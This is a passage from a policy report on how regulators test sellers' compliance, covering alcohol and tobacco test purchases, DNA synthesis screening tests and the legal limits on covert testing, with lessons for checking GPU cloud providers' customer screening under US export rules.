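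A court can impose an unlimited fine for persistent selling and suspend the licence for up to three months. The police or trading standards can instead let the shop avoid prosecution by stopping alcohol sales for two to fourteen days. Either can also ask the council to review the licence, and the council can then add conditions, suspend the licence or revoke it. Under Home Office guidance, councils should seriously consider revoking a licence, even the first time, when premises are being used to further serious kinds of crime, which include underage drinking that harms young people.

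The three-month limit means officials have to return soon after a failed test. A shop that sells to a tester in January and in June has broken the law twice but has not sold "persistently". Evidence on how shops behave after a check suggests that this timing matters.

### How long shops stay careful

Wagenaar, Toomey and Erickson (2005), in *Preventing youth access to alcohol*, followed 20 cities in the American Midwest for four years. Every other week, research staff used the same script to try to buy alcohol without showing identification at 602 bars and other places where people drink on site, and at 340 shops. During the study, some establishments received enforcement checks and some managers received training. Because the researchers measured so often, they could see both the immediate effect of a check and whether it lasted.

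A check immediately cut the likelihood of a sale by 17 per cent. In shops the effect disappeared within three months, while in bars and restaurants about half of it, an 8.2 per cent reduction, remained. The effect spread little beyond the places checked. Training had mixed results, and a companion summary, *Complying with the Minimum Drinking Age*, describes the effects of the brief version of the training as minimal.

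These reductions are relative, so a shop that would have sold on 30 per cent of attempts would sell on about 25 per cent just after a check. If the effect in shops declines linearly to zero over three months, one check a year reduces sales by about 2 per cent averaged over the year, while a check every three months reduces them by 8.5 per cent. The study was not a randomised trial, and it tested only one level of intensity. It concluded that deterrence needs a regular schedule of checks.

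The finding points to a weakness in the British offence. A shop that fails a test, checks ages more carefully for three months and then relapses could avoid the offence, because a second sale counts as persistent only within those three months.

Visits alone are unlikely to explain the large fall in Synar rates. Each visit affects one shop for a few months, so a yearly survey of a sample of shops shouldn't lower a whole state's rate much. The laws, licences and penalties that came with Synar are a more likely cause, with the surveys showing states that they needed them.

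Other studies found larger effects where shops received their results. In a Swedish study, *Compliance Checks Decrease Cigarette Sales Rates to Pseudo-Underaged Mystery Shoppers*, a municipality gave shops information, sent in buyers who looked underage, and told the shops how they had done. Refusals rose from 70.4 to 95.8 per cent, compared with a rise from 80.0 to 85.2 per cent in a group without the checks. The increase was about 20 percentage points larger in the first group, although that group started lower and so had more room to improve. *Effectiveness of a Community-Based Intervention to Increase Supermarket Vendors' Compliance*, a Spanish pilot study of alcohol sales, cites earlier research in which shops improved more if their owners received a letter summarising their test results. Most of those owners said they had shown the letter to their staff. Regulators that test shops without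 reporting the results miss this inexpensive way to improve compliance.

### Fewer sales to testers, and less smoking

A fall in sales to testers matters mainly if fewer young people smoke or drink as a result, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

Stead and Lancaster's *Can illegal cigarette sales to underage youth be prevented* (2005) reviewed 35 studies of efforts to stop shops selling tobacco to minors, with searches up to April 2008. Fourteen of the studies had a control group for at least one outcome. Warnings, fines and broader campaigns reduced illegal sales, sometimes by a lot, and worked better than just giving shops information. No approach achieved complete and lasting compliance. Three controlled trials also measured how easily young people thought they could get tobacco and how many smoked, and found little effect on either.

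SAMHSA is more optimistic, citing a 2009 study by Joseph DiFranza and colleagues that compared shops' compliance between 1997 and 2003 with young people's smoking, allowing for prices, media campaigns and smoking restrictions. Each 1 per cent rise in compliance was associated with a 2 per cent fall in the odds of daily smoking. SAMHSA says this shows that enforcement was "directly responsible" for part of the decline. That claim is too strong for a correlation, because places that enforce sales laws well may also discourage smoking in other ways. The size of the estimate is also a reason for caution. If each 1 per cent meant one percentage point, and the estimate held for the whole fall in the national violation rate from 40.1 to 8.5 per cent, better compliance would have cut the odds of daily smoking by nearly half (0.98³¹·⁶ ≈ 0.53). An effect that large should have been easier to find in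 the controlled trials.

Stead and Lancaster offer a way to reconcile the two. Few of the communities in their review kept compliance high for long, so the trials may never have tested what happens when young people can hardly buy tobacco anywhere. That is plausible because a teenager needs only one shop willing to sell, just as an evader applying to several cloud providers needs only one to accept.

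Young people can also stop using shops. The share of smokers under 18 who said they usually bought their cigarettes in a store or gas station fell from 38.7 per cent in 1995 to 14 per cent in 2011, when the rest relied on other sources, such as friends. Similarly, *Regulating Availability*, a review of research on access to alcohol, says that underage drinkers with enough motivation can and do obtain it. Enforcement is still useful, because finding an older friend is more trouble than walking into a shop, and some people will not bother. But a low violation rate among shops is little evidence that the most determined buyers are being stopped.

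### Testers who are too easy to refuse

The National Cancer Institute has warned that test purchases may seriously overestimate how well shops obey the law. The usual testers are unfamiliar, inexperienced non-smokers who follow an artificial script, and a wary shopkeeper may become suspicious. A real teenage smoker knows which shop to use and how to ask. In *Validity of Assessments of Youth Access to Tobacco*, Landrine and Klonoff (2003) studied what they called the "familiarity effect" by comparing the standard single visit with a version in which the testers first became regular customers by buying other goods on several occasions.

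Hrywna, Kong and colleagues used repeated visits in a study in New Jersey, New York City and one county in North Carolina. Their buyers were 18 to 20 years old, worked without a supervisor present and returned to the same shops many times, whether or not they had succeeded before. They were not allowed to lie. If a clerk asked about their age, they had to reply, "Do you want to see my ID?" and then show a genuine driving licence. Most states print licences vertically for people under 21, so the clerk could usually tell that the buyer was underage with barely a look at the text.

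*Identification Checks and Underage Sales of Tobacco Products in New Jersey, 2019-2022* (Kong, Hrywna and colleagues, 2025) reports far worse results than the official figures from other states. Of 2,663 attempts to buy at 70 shops, 49.5 per cent succeeded. Clerks asked for identification in 59 per cent of attempts, and in 15.3 per cent of those they looked at the card and sold anyway. When they scanned the card electronically, they sold in 3.2 per cent of attempts. The success rate was 42.2 per cent in 2019, 68.1 per cent in 2021, during the pandemic, and 40.0 per cent in 2022.

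The gap between 49.5 per cent in New Jersey and 7.6 per cent in West Virginia can't be attributed to familiarity alone, because the buyers' ages, the shops and the states also differ, and the New Jersey sample came from within 25 miles of one city. A fair comparison would send both kinds of tester to the same shops in the same months. Hrywna, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Retailer Compliance With Tobacco 21 in New Jersey, 2019-2020*, nevertheless argue that official inspections should copy young people's behaviour more closely, and a test that is too easy does overstate a shop's compliance.

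Even if artificial tests misstate how often shops sell to minors, they can still show the trend, provided that the testers are equally artificial every year and shops don't get better at spotting them. Failing an easy test is also very informative, because a clerk who sells to a nervous 16-year-old with no story would almost certainly sell to a confident one. And because testers aren't allowed to lie, a shop that fails can't complain that it was tricked.

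*A mystery-shopping study to test enforcement of minimum legal purchasing age*, a Lithuanian study of alcohol sales, told some store chains about its experiment in advance and found no significant difference in the results. Close to 45 per cent of its underage shoppers managed to buy alcohol in 2022. Head offices may not have passed the warning on to cashiers, or the cashiers may have known and not cared. GPU clouds that SemiAnalysis warned in advance did rush to prepare, but they stood to gain customers from a good rating.

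### Buying online

An online seller can't see the buyer, so it has to check age with documents, databases or a courier. This is much closer to what a cloud provider does at sign-up than a check in a shop is. In 2015 Rebecca Williams and colleagues at the University of North Carolina reported 98 attempts by people aged 14 to 17 to buy e-cigarettes online. Seventy-five orders arrived. Eighteen failed for reasons unrelated to age, such as payment problems, and only 5 failed because the seller checked the buyer's age. Of the 80 orders that tested the age check, 75 got through, or 94 per cent. Counting all 23 failures as successful age checks would wrongly lower that figure to 77 per cent.

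The US has since extended to e-cigarettes the rule that an adult must sign for deliveries, so the 2015 figure doesn't show what would happen now. The FDA reports that it had sent online sellers over 465 warning letters by December 2024. That count covers both sales to under-21s and offers of unauthorised products that appeal to young people. It can't be turned into a failure rate without the number of sellers tested.

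Unlike a check in a shop, a remote check may verify the age of someone other than the buyer. A database can confirm that the person with a certain name and address is 45, but that person's son may be placing the order. Cloud providers face the same problem with front companies.

Some regulators make businesses test themselves. Britain's Gambling Commission requires operators of premises such as betting shops, casinos and arcades to run their own test purchases for underage gambling or join a collective programme, and in 2024 it ended an exemption for the smallest operators. This costs the regulator little and produces far more tests than it could run itself. But an operator can choose testers who are easy to refuse, just as a cloud provider can when it tests its own staff.

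### What a cloud regulator can copy

The pass-fail criterion used in age testing would be the easiest part to apply to cloud providers. Testers can record a yes or no for whether a shop sold to a 17-year-old, and they can do the same for whether a provider opened an account without asking who owns the customer. In the Californian survey, whether the clerk asked for identification predicted most of the illegal sales. A regulator could therefore record whether a provider asked about ownership as well as whether it approved the applicant. It could also use eligible applicants, just as the Swedish tests used buyers who were old enough but looked underage. An application from a Danish-owned company with an ordinary business would be enough to test whether the provider asks about ownership.

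A regulator that tests cloud providers should publish its results too, but it should give a provider that fails time to fix the fault and pass a second test before naming it. The FDA's database covers shops that passed as well as shops that failed, so outsiders can judge how common failure is. It also shows teenagers which shops have sold to minors. This hardly matters for tobacco, but a public list of GPU clouds that approved a front company would help anyone planning to use one.

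Age is easier to check than who controls a cloud customer. A clerk can read age off a card in seconds, whereas lawyers can disagree about control. No card states who controls a company, so cloud providers have no equivalent of the electronic scanner that brought illegal sales down to 3.2 per cent of attempts in New Jersey.

Repeated testing is worth copying but expensive. West Virginia's 1,911 attempts in a year are more than six times the 300 applications in the cloud programme costed earlier, and each of those applications cost about $22,000. If the effect of a check on a cloud provider wore off as quickly as it does at an American off-licence, the regulator would have to test each provider every three months. For the 209 providers on SemiAnalysis's list, that would be 836 applications a year, at nearly $19 million. Nobody knows how quickly the effect would wear off. A provider that rewrote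 its sign-up software after failing a test may stay fixed for years, while a salesperson with a target to meet may forget the warning as fast as a shop clerk. A regulator could send cheap written enquiries every quarter to see whether staff still ask about ownership, and apply as an invented company only once a year.

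## Tests of DNA synthesis companies

Laboratories can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want. Short pieces arrive within a day in many parts of the world and gene-length ones in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American non-profit partnership. Most of this DNA is used for vaccines, diagnostics and ordinary research, but a few of the sequences a customer could order would help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin.

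DNA synthesis is more like cloud computing than any other trade that people have tested. A DNA company has to judge who the customer is and what the customer wants, not just check the buyer's age as a tobacco shop does. DNA companies sell remotely, mainly to businesses and universities, and some of their customers are resellers. A buyer refused by one company can try another. Until November 2026, the companies screened mostly because they had agreed among themselves to do it.

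The parallel with cloud providers is weaker in one respect, because a DNA company can read the sequence it is asked to make, while a cloud provider sees how many GPUs a customer wants but generally not what will run on them. A false story about the customer's purpose is therefore harder for a cloud provider to catch.

### Checking the customer and the sequence

DNA synthesis companies began comparing orders with databases of dangerous organisms in the early 2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In November 2009, five of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common protocol for screening sequences and customers. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010.

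The field calls a sequence that could contribute to a dangerous pathogen or toxin a "sequence of concern". *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent texts from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the British government, the IGSC and the White House, and finds that they agree on a two-tier system. Under this system, the company verifies every customer's identity and, if the order contains a sequence of concern, also checks that the customer and the intended use are legitimate. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the ISO standard also expects sellers and resellers to know who the end users are.

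Under EBRC's suggested practice, a DNA company need only confirm an email address or telephone number in the first tier of screening, which is little more than most cloud services asked of free-trial customers in 2014. This can be enough because the sequence, which the customer can't easily misrepresent, triggers the second tier. In that tier, the company may ask for a research plan, past publications, a grant number or the name of the institution's biosafety officer, and it should refuse the order if it can't establish legitimacy.

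A cloud regulator could copy the two tiers by using the size of the order as the trigger. But many honest customers want 800 GPUs, so the second tier would affect more of them than it does in DNA synthesis, and a start-up has no biosafety officer for the provider to call. Cost needn't be an obstacle for cloud providers. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a figure of £0.95 per order for legitimacy checks on gene-length DNA. It also reports that cost is a major reason why many DNA companies still don't screen, which makes sense because the product is cheap. A cloud provider could spend a thousand times as much, £950, on checking the customer for a cluster contract, and that would be a tiny share of the contract's value.

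### One newspaper order, then 38 companies

In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* made the first well-known test purchase. He invented a company, gave a London house as the delivery address and ordered a short piece of the smallpox genome, 78 letters out of about 185,000. He had consulted scientists about how to make it as harmless as possible. Epstein and colleagues write that many companies then screened inconsistently or not at all, and that they did not screen pieces this short because of the risk of false alarms. The order showed that one seller would ship one fragment, but not how common that was.

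In October 2023 Edison, Toner and Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a much larger test, overseen by the FBI, to see whether screening would stop a buyer who had made some effort to disguise an order. Of the 38 companies they tried, 36 shipped the fragments, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus*, the team received all the genetic material needed to recreate the 1918 virus and the toxin ricin. The team concluded that nearly all the screening in use at the time "failed to reject lightly disguised orders".

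If the 38 companies are a random sample of DNA sellers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that would have shipped is about 83 to 98.5 per cent, and even the lower figure is very bad. Consortium membership made no visible difference, since 24 of the 25 non-members shipped too. But the test included only 13 members, so the true share of members that would have shipped could be as low as two-thirds.

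The interval doesn't cover every source of error. Companies that use the same screening software tend to miss the same orders, so the 36 failures may come from only a few faults, and a different order might have got through much more or much less often. The test does show that these particular orders would have got through almost anywhere.

Epstein and colleagues report that the IGSC called the result misleading because the fragments were not regulated, so the companies had sold them lawfully. American rules require government authorisation to possess the complete genomes of some viruses, but they often don't cover fragments of those genomes. Export rules are stricter about fragments. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains that export control is the main way of penalising a DNA company in most countries, but it applies only to shipments abroad. GAO's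 front company exploited much the same gap when it bought military technology inside the United States.

The MIT team and the companies judged the test by different standards, so both can be right. The researchers thought the companies should have refused the orders, and they did obtain material that a stranger should not have. The companies thought their duty was to comply with the law, and they may not have broken it.

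Since then, federal research funders have adopted a screening framework (in 2024), the IGSC has updated its protocol, and companies have gained a standard set of sequences for checking their software. But no one appears to have published a repeat of the MIT test, so there is no comparable figure for how much companies catch now.

### The stress test with varied customers

EBRC set out to run a broader exercise in 2024 and 2025. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan to send orders through the companies' normal channels from customers with different attributes, for sequences with different levels of risk. Testers would follow each order from submission, through any questions the company asks, to its final decision. EBRC wanted to learn how widely companies screen, where their practices differ, which companies need help, and which worrying sequences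 no company flags.

Like paired applications, test orders that vary both the customer and the sequence show what a company is reacting to. A company is following the guidance if it refuses to ship a dangerous sequence to an unknown buyer, but ships that buyer a harmless one and ships the dangerous one to an established virology laboratory. If it refuses every order from the unknown buyer, it is turning away legitimate customers. A test of cloud providers would vary both the type of customer and the size of the order in the same way.

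EBRC consulted the companies about what to test, which probably made the exercise more useful to them but also told the industry that it was coming. The companies would not have known which orders were tests, but a firm that expects a test at some point in the year may look harder at strange orders all year. The results could therefore make the industry's screening look slightly better than it normally is.

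In June 2025 EBRC's director for security programmes wrote that early results would be available soon, but EBRC's project page had no results in August 2026. EBRC had planned an anonymised report for briefing stakeholders, so some officials and companies may have seen findings that the public hasn't.

The exercise's funder, the grant-maker Sentinel Bio, has good reasons for wanting some discretion. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the funder's goals for 2030, one of which is that published information should leave a bad actor unsure which companies might let an order through. Two others are that over 80 per cent of companies screen both orders and customers, and that 90 per cent of providers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic red-teaming. These two are compatible only if the 90 per cent refers to companies that screen,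 or if coverage rises well above 80 per cent. If 80 per cent of companies screened and 90 per cent of those identified the sequences correctly, 28 per cent of all companies would still fail, and a buyer who didn't know which ones would need three or four attempts on average to find one.

### Three ways to assess a company

In a June 2025 document for the White House, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, Mackelprang compares proficiency tests, audits and stress tests. She uses "stress test" for what this report calls a covert test.

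| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Proficiency test | Shows whether the company has a given level of capability | Doesn't measure everyday performance or reveal how the company makes decisions; can't assess follow-up questions, reports to police or record keeping |
| Audit | The only method that can cover every part of screening; works well in other industries; should give insight into real decisions | Companies must open private records; all parties must agree on the standard; can be expensive; only as good as the records |
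| Stress test | Measures performance in real conditions; can track change over time; useful for benchmarking | Payment methods, addresses and customer identities are hard to set up; some orders may end in a report to the FBI |

Mackelprang adds that testers need consistent assurances from the FBI about what happens when a company reports them, partly so that agents don't waste time on invented customers.

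Her most important finding for cloud regulators is that by mid-2025 sequence screening was ready for independent testing, but customer screening was not. In her view, an assessor can judge a company only on things that are clearly defined and that someone knows how to measure. She therefore recommended that federally funded laboratories buy only from companies that had passed an independent test of sequence screening. For customer screening and everything else, she would accept a signed declaration for the time being. She thought a proficiency test using invented customers could be ready within 12 to 18 months, given enough money and attention.

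Sequence screening reached that point first through deliberate effort. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes how an IGSC working group built a prototype test set. Four developers of screening software ran sequences from three groups of controlled organisms through their own tools. The group sorted the results into common categories, looked for conflicts and resolved them through discussion. The paper treats these disagreements as part of the work, since a sequence on which good tools differ has no obvious right answer.

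The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, then built an official test set, with pass marks that industry broadly supports. NIST reports both accuracy, the share of all sequences that screening software classifies correctly, and recall, the share of dangerous sequences that it flags. The difference matters because most orders are harmless. On a set of 200 sequences, 20 of them dangerous, software that flags nothing scores 90 per cent for accuracy and zero for recall.

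Mackelprang wanted assessors to use only sequences that clearly meet the definition. That is fair to companies, but a perfect score on such a test is little evidence that a company would catch disguised orders like those the MIT team sent. The same company can therefore get opposite results on a proficiency test and a covert test without either result being wrong.

*Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed combining test orders with audits. A federal agency would authorise private red teams to place test orders containing sequences of concern, and auditors would separately examine each company's procedures. Over time, the tests would include attempts to deceive staff. Advance authorisation would also deal with much of the FBI problem.

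### From promises to a federal requirement

American policy has moved from trusting companies' own statements towards testing them, with a long gap in the middle.

| Measure | Testing or penalties | Status, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Told the Department of Homeland Security to design stress tests and NIST to develop test sequences | Revoked January 2025 |
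| Screening framework, April 2024 | No testing; federally funded buyers had to use companies that attested to their own screening | Replaced |
| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | Ordered a revised or new framework with "verifiable" screening | Carried out 15 months late |
| NIST test set | Open test, run by third parties | Voluntary testing since October 2025 |
| National policy NSTM-6, November 2026 | NIST red-teams suppliers; violations can cost federal funding | Phasing in until October 2027 |
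| Senate bill S. 3741, January 2026 | Would require screening, audits and adversarial testing | Pending |
| EU Biotech Act | Would make screening a legal duty for sellers | Proposal |

The 2024 framework listed six duties for companies, the first being to attest publicly that they carried out the other five. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* notes that the framework was based on the 2023 order, which was revoked in January 2025. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the US health department, then said that agencies would revise or replace the framework. The deadline passed in August 2025, and laboratories had no settled rule for the next 15 months.

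The replacement is much stronger. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must run every order of 50 or more letters through a screening system that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards and red-team both the screening systems and the suppliers. If it tests them by placing what look like ordinary orders, this will be the closest official precedent for covert tests of cloud providers. If it openly hands over test sequences, the British sanctions test is a better comparison.

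Buyers face the harshest penalties. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. A supplier that fails NIST's tests would presumably lose its certification and its federally funded customers. BIS similarly regulates foreign data centres through the companies that sell them chips. The US government could extend this approach to cloud computing by requiring federal contractors and grant holders to rent GPUs only from providers that have passed a test.

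NTI points out that this approach does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and that suppliers who serve only them have little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, reports two more gaps. The policy applies to new benchtop machines, which make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, but not to the many already in use, and NIST has been given a lot of work without guaranteed funding. Drew Endy of Stanford nevertheless called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

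Congress could close the first gap. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* argues for S. 3741, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar. A second bill, H.R. 10197, reached the House on 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and aims for enactment early in the next Congress. Both bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce a new bill.

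Much of the industry wants a law requiring screening, which is unusual. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an article by a DNA company in The Scientist, asked for national standards and real consequences for firms that ignore them. Companies that screen pay for it and lose some sales to those that don't. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British estimate that screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. That ratio must depend heavily on the assumed likelihood of an attack, which GAO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also disagreed about in the case of radioactive sources.

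Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes the American measures alongside similar initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep access to American customers. That incentive would be weaker for GPU clouds, because the foreign providers BIS worries about most may have few American customers.

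### Agreeing on the right answer first

The dispute over the MIT test would have been much shorter if the government had said beforehand what a company should do with such an order. DNA companies had already disagreed about screening in 2009. One group wanted human experts to examine doubtful matches, while two large manufacturers proposed a cheaper automated check against a preselected list that would be kept up to date. The same order could have failed under one system and passed under the other. The two manufacturers dropped their proposal within months, but Mackelprang reports that companies still have very different ideas about which orders they should report to the police.

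Cloud regulation is roughly where DNA screening was before the test set. A company that supplies chips to a foreign data centre must obtain "sufficient information" about how the data centre checks its customers, but nobody has defined "sufficient". If a regulator ran covert tests now and announced that most providers had failed, it would probably be told, as the MIT team was, that the providers had done nothing unlawful.

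BIS could use the working group's method by giving the same 100 invented company files to five experienced compliance teams and asking each team to approve, question or refuse every customer. If all five agreed on 70 files, BIS could put those in a proficiency test with a pass mark and base the covert profiles on the same patterns. The other 30 would show where the rule is unclear, perhaps because a lender or a minority shareholder might count as controlling the customer. BIS could settle those questions in guidance before testing anyone on them.

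This need not delay all testing. EBRC designed its stress test while customer screening still lacked a measurable standard, because it wanted to learn what companies do. A regulator can do the same with cloud providers now if it treats the early rounds as research and does not penalise providers for their answers before it has defined the correct ones.

Even if companies agree on how to handle each order, a buyer could still evade screening by dividing an order among several of them. Each company may see only a harmless-looking part, screen it correctly and ship it. Esvelt warned about this when the new policy came out. In 2004, the biologist George Church proposed a central clearinghouse that would investigate suspicious matches and look for related orders at other companies. Under the new policy, verified screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities. This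 should help, but parts that no system flags will go unreported. Foreign sellers would be outside the system, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA providers at about 34 per cent.

Restricted companies can split their orders for computing power in the same way, so some test profiles should apply to two or three cloud providers at once. If every order is below the BIS threshold, the providers may all be right to approve them, and the regulator shouldn't record a failure against any of them. The test would check whether anyone, including the regulator, can add the orders together.

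## The law on lying to a provider in order to test it

Applying for GPUs as an invented customer means lying to a company, which in most countries isn't a crime by itself. It can become one if the tester obtains money or property, forges a document, misleads an official or a public registry, or enters a computer system without permission. Officials are exempt from several of these laws, but universities and think tanks usually have no exemptions.

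### American law

The main legal risk for a private tester in the United States is wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money or property through lies sent electronically. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of a painting contractor who had lied about his supplier to win public work, and held that prosecutors need not show he meant to cause a financial loss. A tester who rents eight GPUs under a false name and pays full price therefore can't use the provider's lack of financial loss as a defense. A tester who plans from the start to stop before entering a contract is much safer, because they never intend to obtain anything.

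The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind BIS's rules, separately bans misleading the Commerce Department about an export, even "indirectly through any other person". If a tester declares a false owner to a data centre in Malaysia, the data centre could include the declaration in records it gives its chip supplier, and the supplier could give those records to BIS. It isn't clear that this would be an offence today.

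Computer-misuse law is less of a threat than it used to be. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington concluded that researchers would not commit a federal crime by breaking job websites' terms to test them for discrimination with invented applicants. Since 2022 the Justice Department has also told its prosecutors that creating a fake account on a hiring or housing site is not enough for a charge. The department can change that policy, and a provider can still sue for breach of contract, though the damages may be small. After television reporters lied to get jobs at the supermarket chain Food Lion, a jury awarded the company more than $5.5 million, but in 1999 an appeals court left it with $2.

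The federal laws on computer misuse and on false identity documents both exempt "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. BIS's enforcement office, whose agents can make arrests, should qualify. A contractor working under its written instructions probably would too, but a think tank acting alone would not.

Sanctions law is a smaller obstacle because an invented customer isn't a sanctioned person. It would become a problem if a tester paid a real company in Iran to pose as the parent company. Most Treasury sanctions programmes permit the official business of the US government, including work by its contractors, but private testers would need a licence.

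State law can also apply. In California, for example, recording a confidential telephone call is generally a crime unless everyone on the line agrees.

### British law

In Britain, fraud by false representation requires dishonesty and an intention to gain money or property, or to make someone else lose it or risk losing it, so a test that stops before the contract is again safer. Forgery law is stricter and covers false bank statements and company certificates as well as passports. Separately, the Identity Documents Act 2010 makes it an offence to possess a false passport or driving licence without a reasonable excuse.

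A tester who sets up a front company needs a real director who has agreed to take part, because since November 2025 new directors have had to prove their identity. It is also an offence to give the company registry false information without a reasonable excuse.

Under Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, a public body needs an authorisation when someone working for it builds a relationship with a person in order to obtain information covertly. A single purchase in a shop may not involve a relationship, but three weeks of calls with a GPU salesperson probably would. Since 2021 some bodies have also been able to authorise the person working for them to commit crimes, if this is necessary and proportionate, which makes the conduct lawful for all purposes. These bodies include the tax authority (which enforces export controls), the Financial Conduct Authority and the Gambling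 Commission. Parliament would have to add a new cloud regulator to the list.

Researchers can't apply for this permission. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 has had no defence for good-faith research, although ministers said in December 2025 that they were considering one.

If the tester's log identifies the salesperson, British and European data-protection law normally requires the testing organisation to tell that person it is collecting information about them. Regulators are exempt where doing so would undermine their work. Private testers can avoid the problem by leaving names out of the log, as the *Domijn* researchers did.

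### Offering an opportunity and applying pressure

Entrapment means that an official causes someone to commit an offence that they would not otherwise have committed. In American federal courts, the defence requires that the government induced the crime and that the defendant was not already disposed to commit it. Offering an ordinary opportunity to commit a crime isn't inducement. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who ordered illegal material after undercover agents had been writing to him for 26 months, because the government had not shown that he was disposed to order it before the agents first wrote to him.

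Entrapment is not a defence in English law, but a judge can stop a prosecution that would be an abuse of the court's process. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords asked whether the police had done more than present an unexceptional opportunity to commit a crime. It also accepted that officials enforcing regulatory laws may need to carry out random tests. The usual example is a test purchase of alcohol by a 16-year-old.

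Under either approach, a tester may send the ordinary enquiry form for 800 GPUs and lie in answer to the provider's questions. Legal problems start if the tester offers to pay double to skip the ownership form, or keeps asking for a month after being refused. A real evader might do both, so the most realistic red-team applications are also the most open to challenge in court. It is sensible to use these applications to find weaknesses and to base punishment on plainer ones.

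Entrapment matters less when the penalty is civil. The defence developed in criminal law, and BIS can impose civil penalties for many export violations without proving intent. Entrapment can still matter when a licence is at stake. In 1973 California's Supreme Court allowed a doctor to raise the defence in disciplinary proceedings after investigators had posed as patients to get prescriptions. Even if a test is legally sound, getting a salesperson to give in under heavy pressure is weak evidence of how the provider treats ordinary applicants.

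### What to settle before the first application

A named senior official should authorise a programme in writing before it begins. The authorisation should list the providers, the false statements testers may make, the spending limit, the stopping point and the people who can call off a test. Testers also need a promise that the agency will pay their legal costs.

Testers who have authorisation can still be arrested if the police don't know about it. In September 2019 two security consultants broke into a county courthouse in Iowa at night, as their contract with the state's court administration allowed. Nobody had told the county, and the sheriff had them arrested and charged with burglary. Prosecutors dropped the case about four months later.

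For DNA synthesis, Mackelprang recommended that the government designate an office to deal with outside testers and endorse or support their work. Cloud testers need such an office too, because a report about an invented customer could go to several agencies. A provider might call BIS or the FBI. The front company's bank might file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury, and American law forbids the bank to tell its customer about the report. The Department of Homeland Security hosts a centre that stops agencies from interfering with each other's export investigations, so BIS could register each invented company there. BIS should also tell the intelligence agencies about these companies, because they might otherwise spend months studying a fictitious parent company in Shenzhen.

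A simple rule on documents is easier to enforce. The company, its registration and its director should all be real, and nobody's identity should be used without their consent.

The findings should also protect the provider's staff by describing the decision without naming the person who made it, because a salesperson who followed a bad procedure shouldn't lose their job over one test. Testers should keep the findings on a restricted system, since an evader could use them. The 2018 Act already makes most of what BIS learns through enforcement confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides releasing it is in the national interest.

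Before publishing a failure, the regulator could give the provider 90 days to fix it, as software researchers commonly do. The provider would also need that time to look for existing customers who got through screening the same way. If the test suggests that a manager knowingly helped the applicant, the regulator should tell investigators first.

### Whether BIS may run the tests

BIS has clearer authority to go undercover than most regulators do. The 2018 Act lets BIS's enforcement office run undercover operations and set up companies for them, but only to detect and prosecute violations. Testing a provider that BIS suspects fits that purpose well, while randomly testing providers it has no reason to suspect fits less well.

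Another law could force BIS to announce a large survey. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that asks ten or more people the same questions must generally invite public comment and get approval from the White House budget office. The Act exempts investigations of particular firms, but it might apply to an identical enquiry sent to 209 GPU providers. In 2011 the US health department gave public notice of a plan to have callers pose as patients seeking appointments with doctors, then dropped it within days of a newspaper story. An announced survey could still work, since providers wouldn't know which applications were tests, but BIS would need political support.

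### The dispute over the November rule

Even if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can test providers, it needs a valid rule to test them against. BIS argues that because it already controlled chips exported to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, controlling chips that serve those companies remotely is "a logical extension of existing controls". The licence requirement applies to exports and transfers of chips. The regulations have long defined a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in who uses an item or what it is used for, which gives BIS an argument for covering chips already installed abroad.

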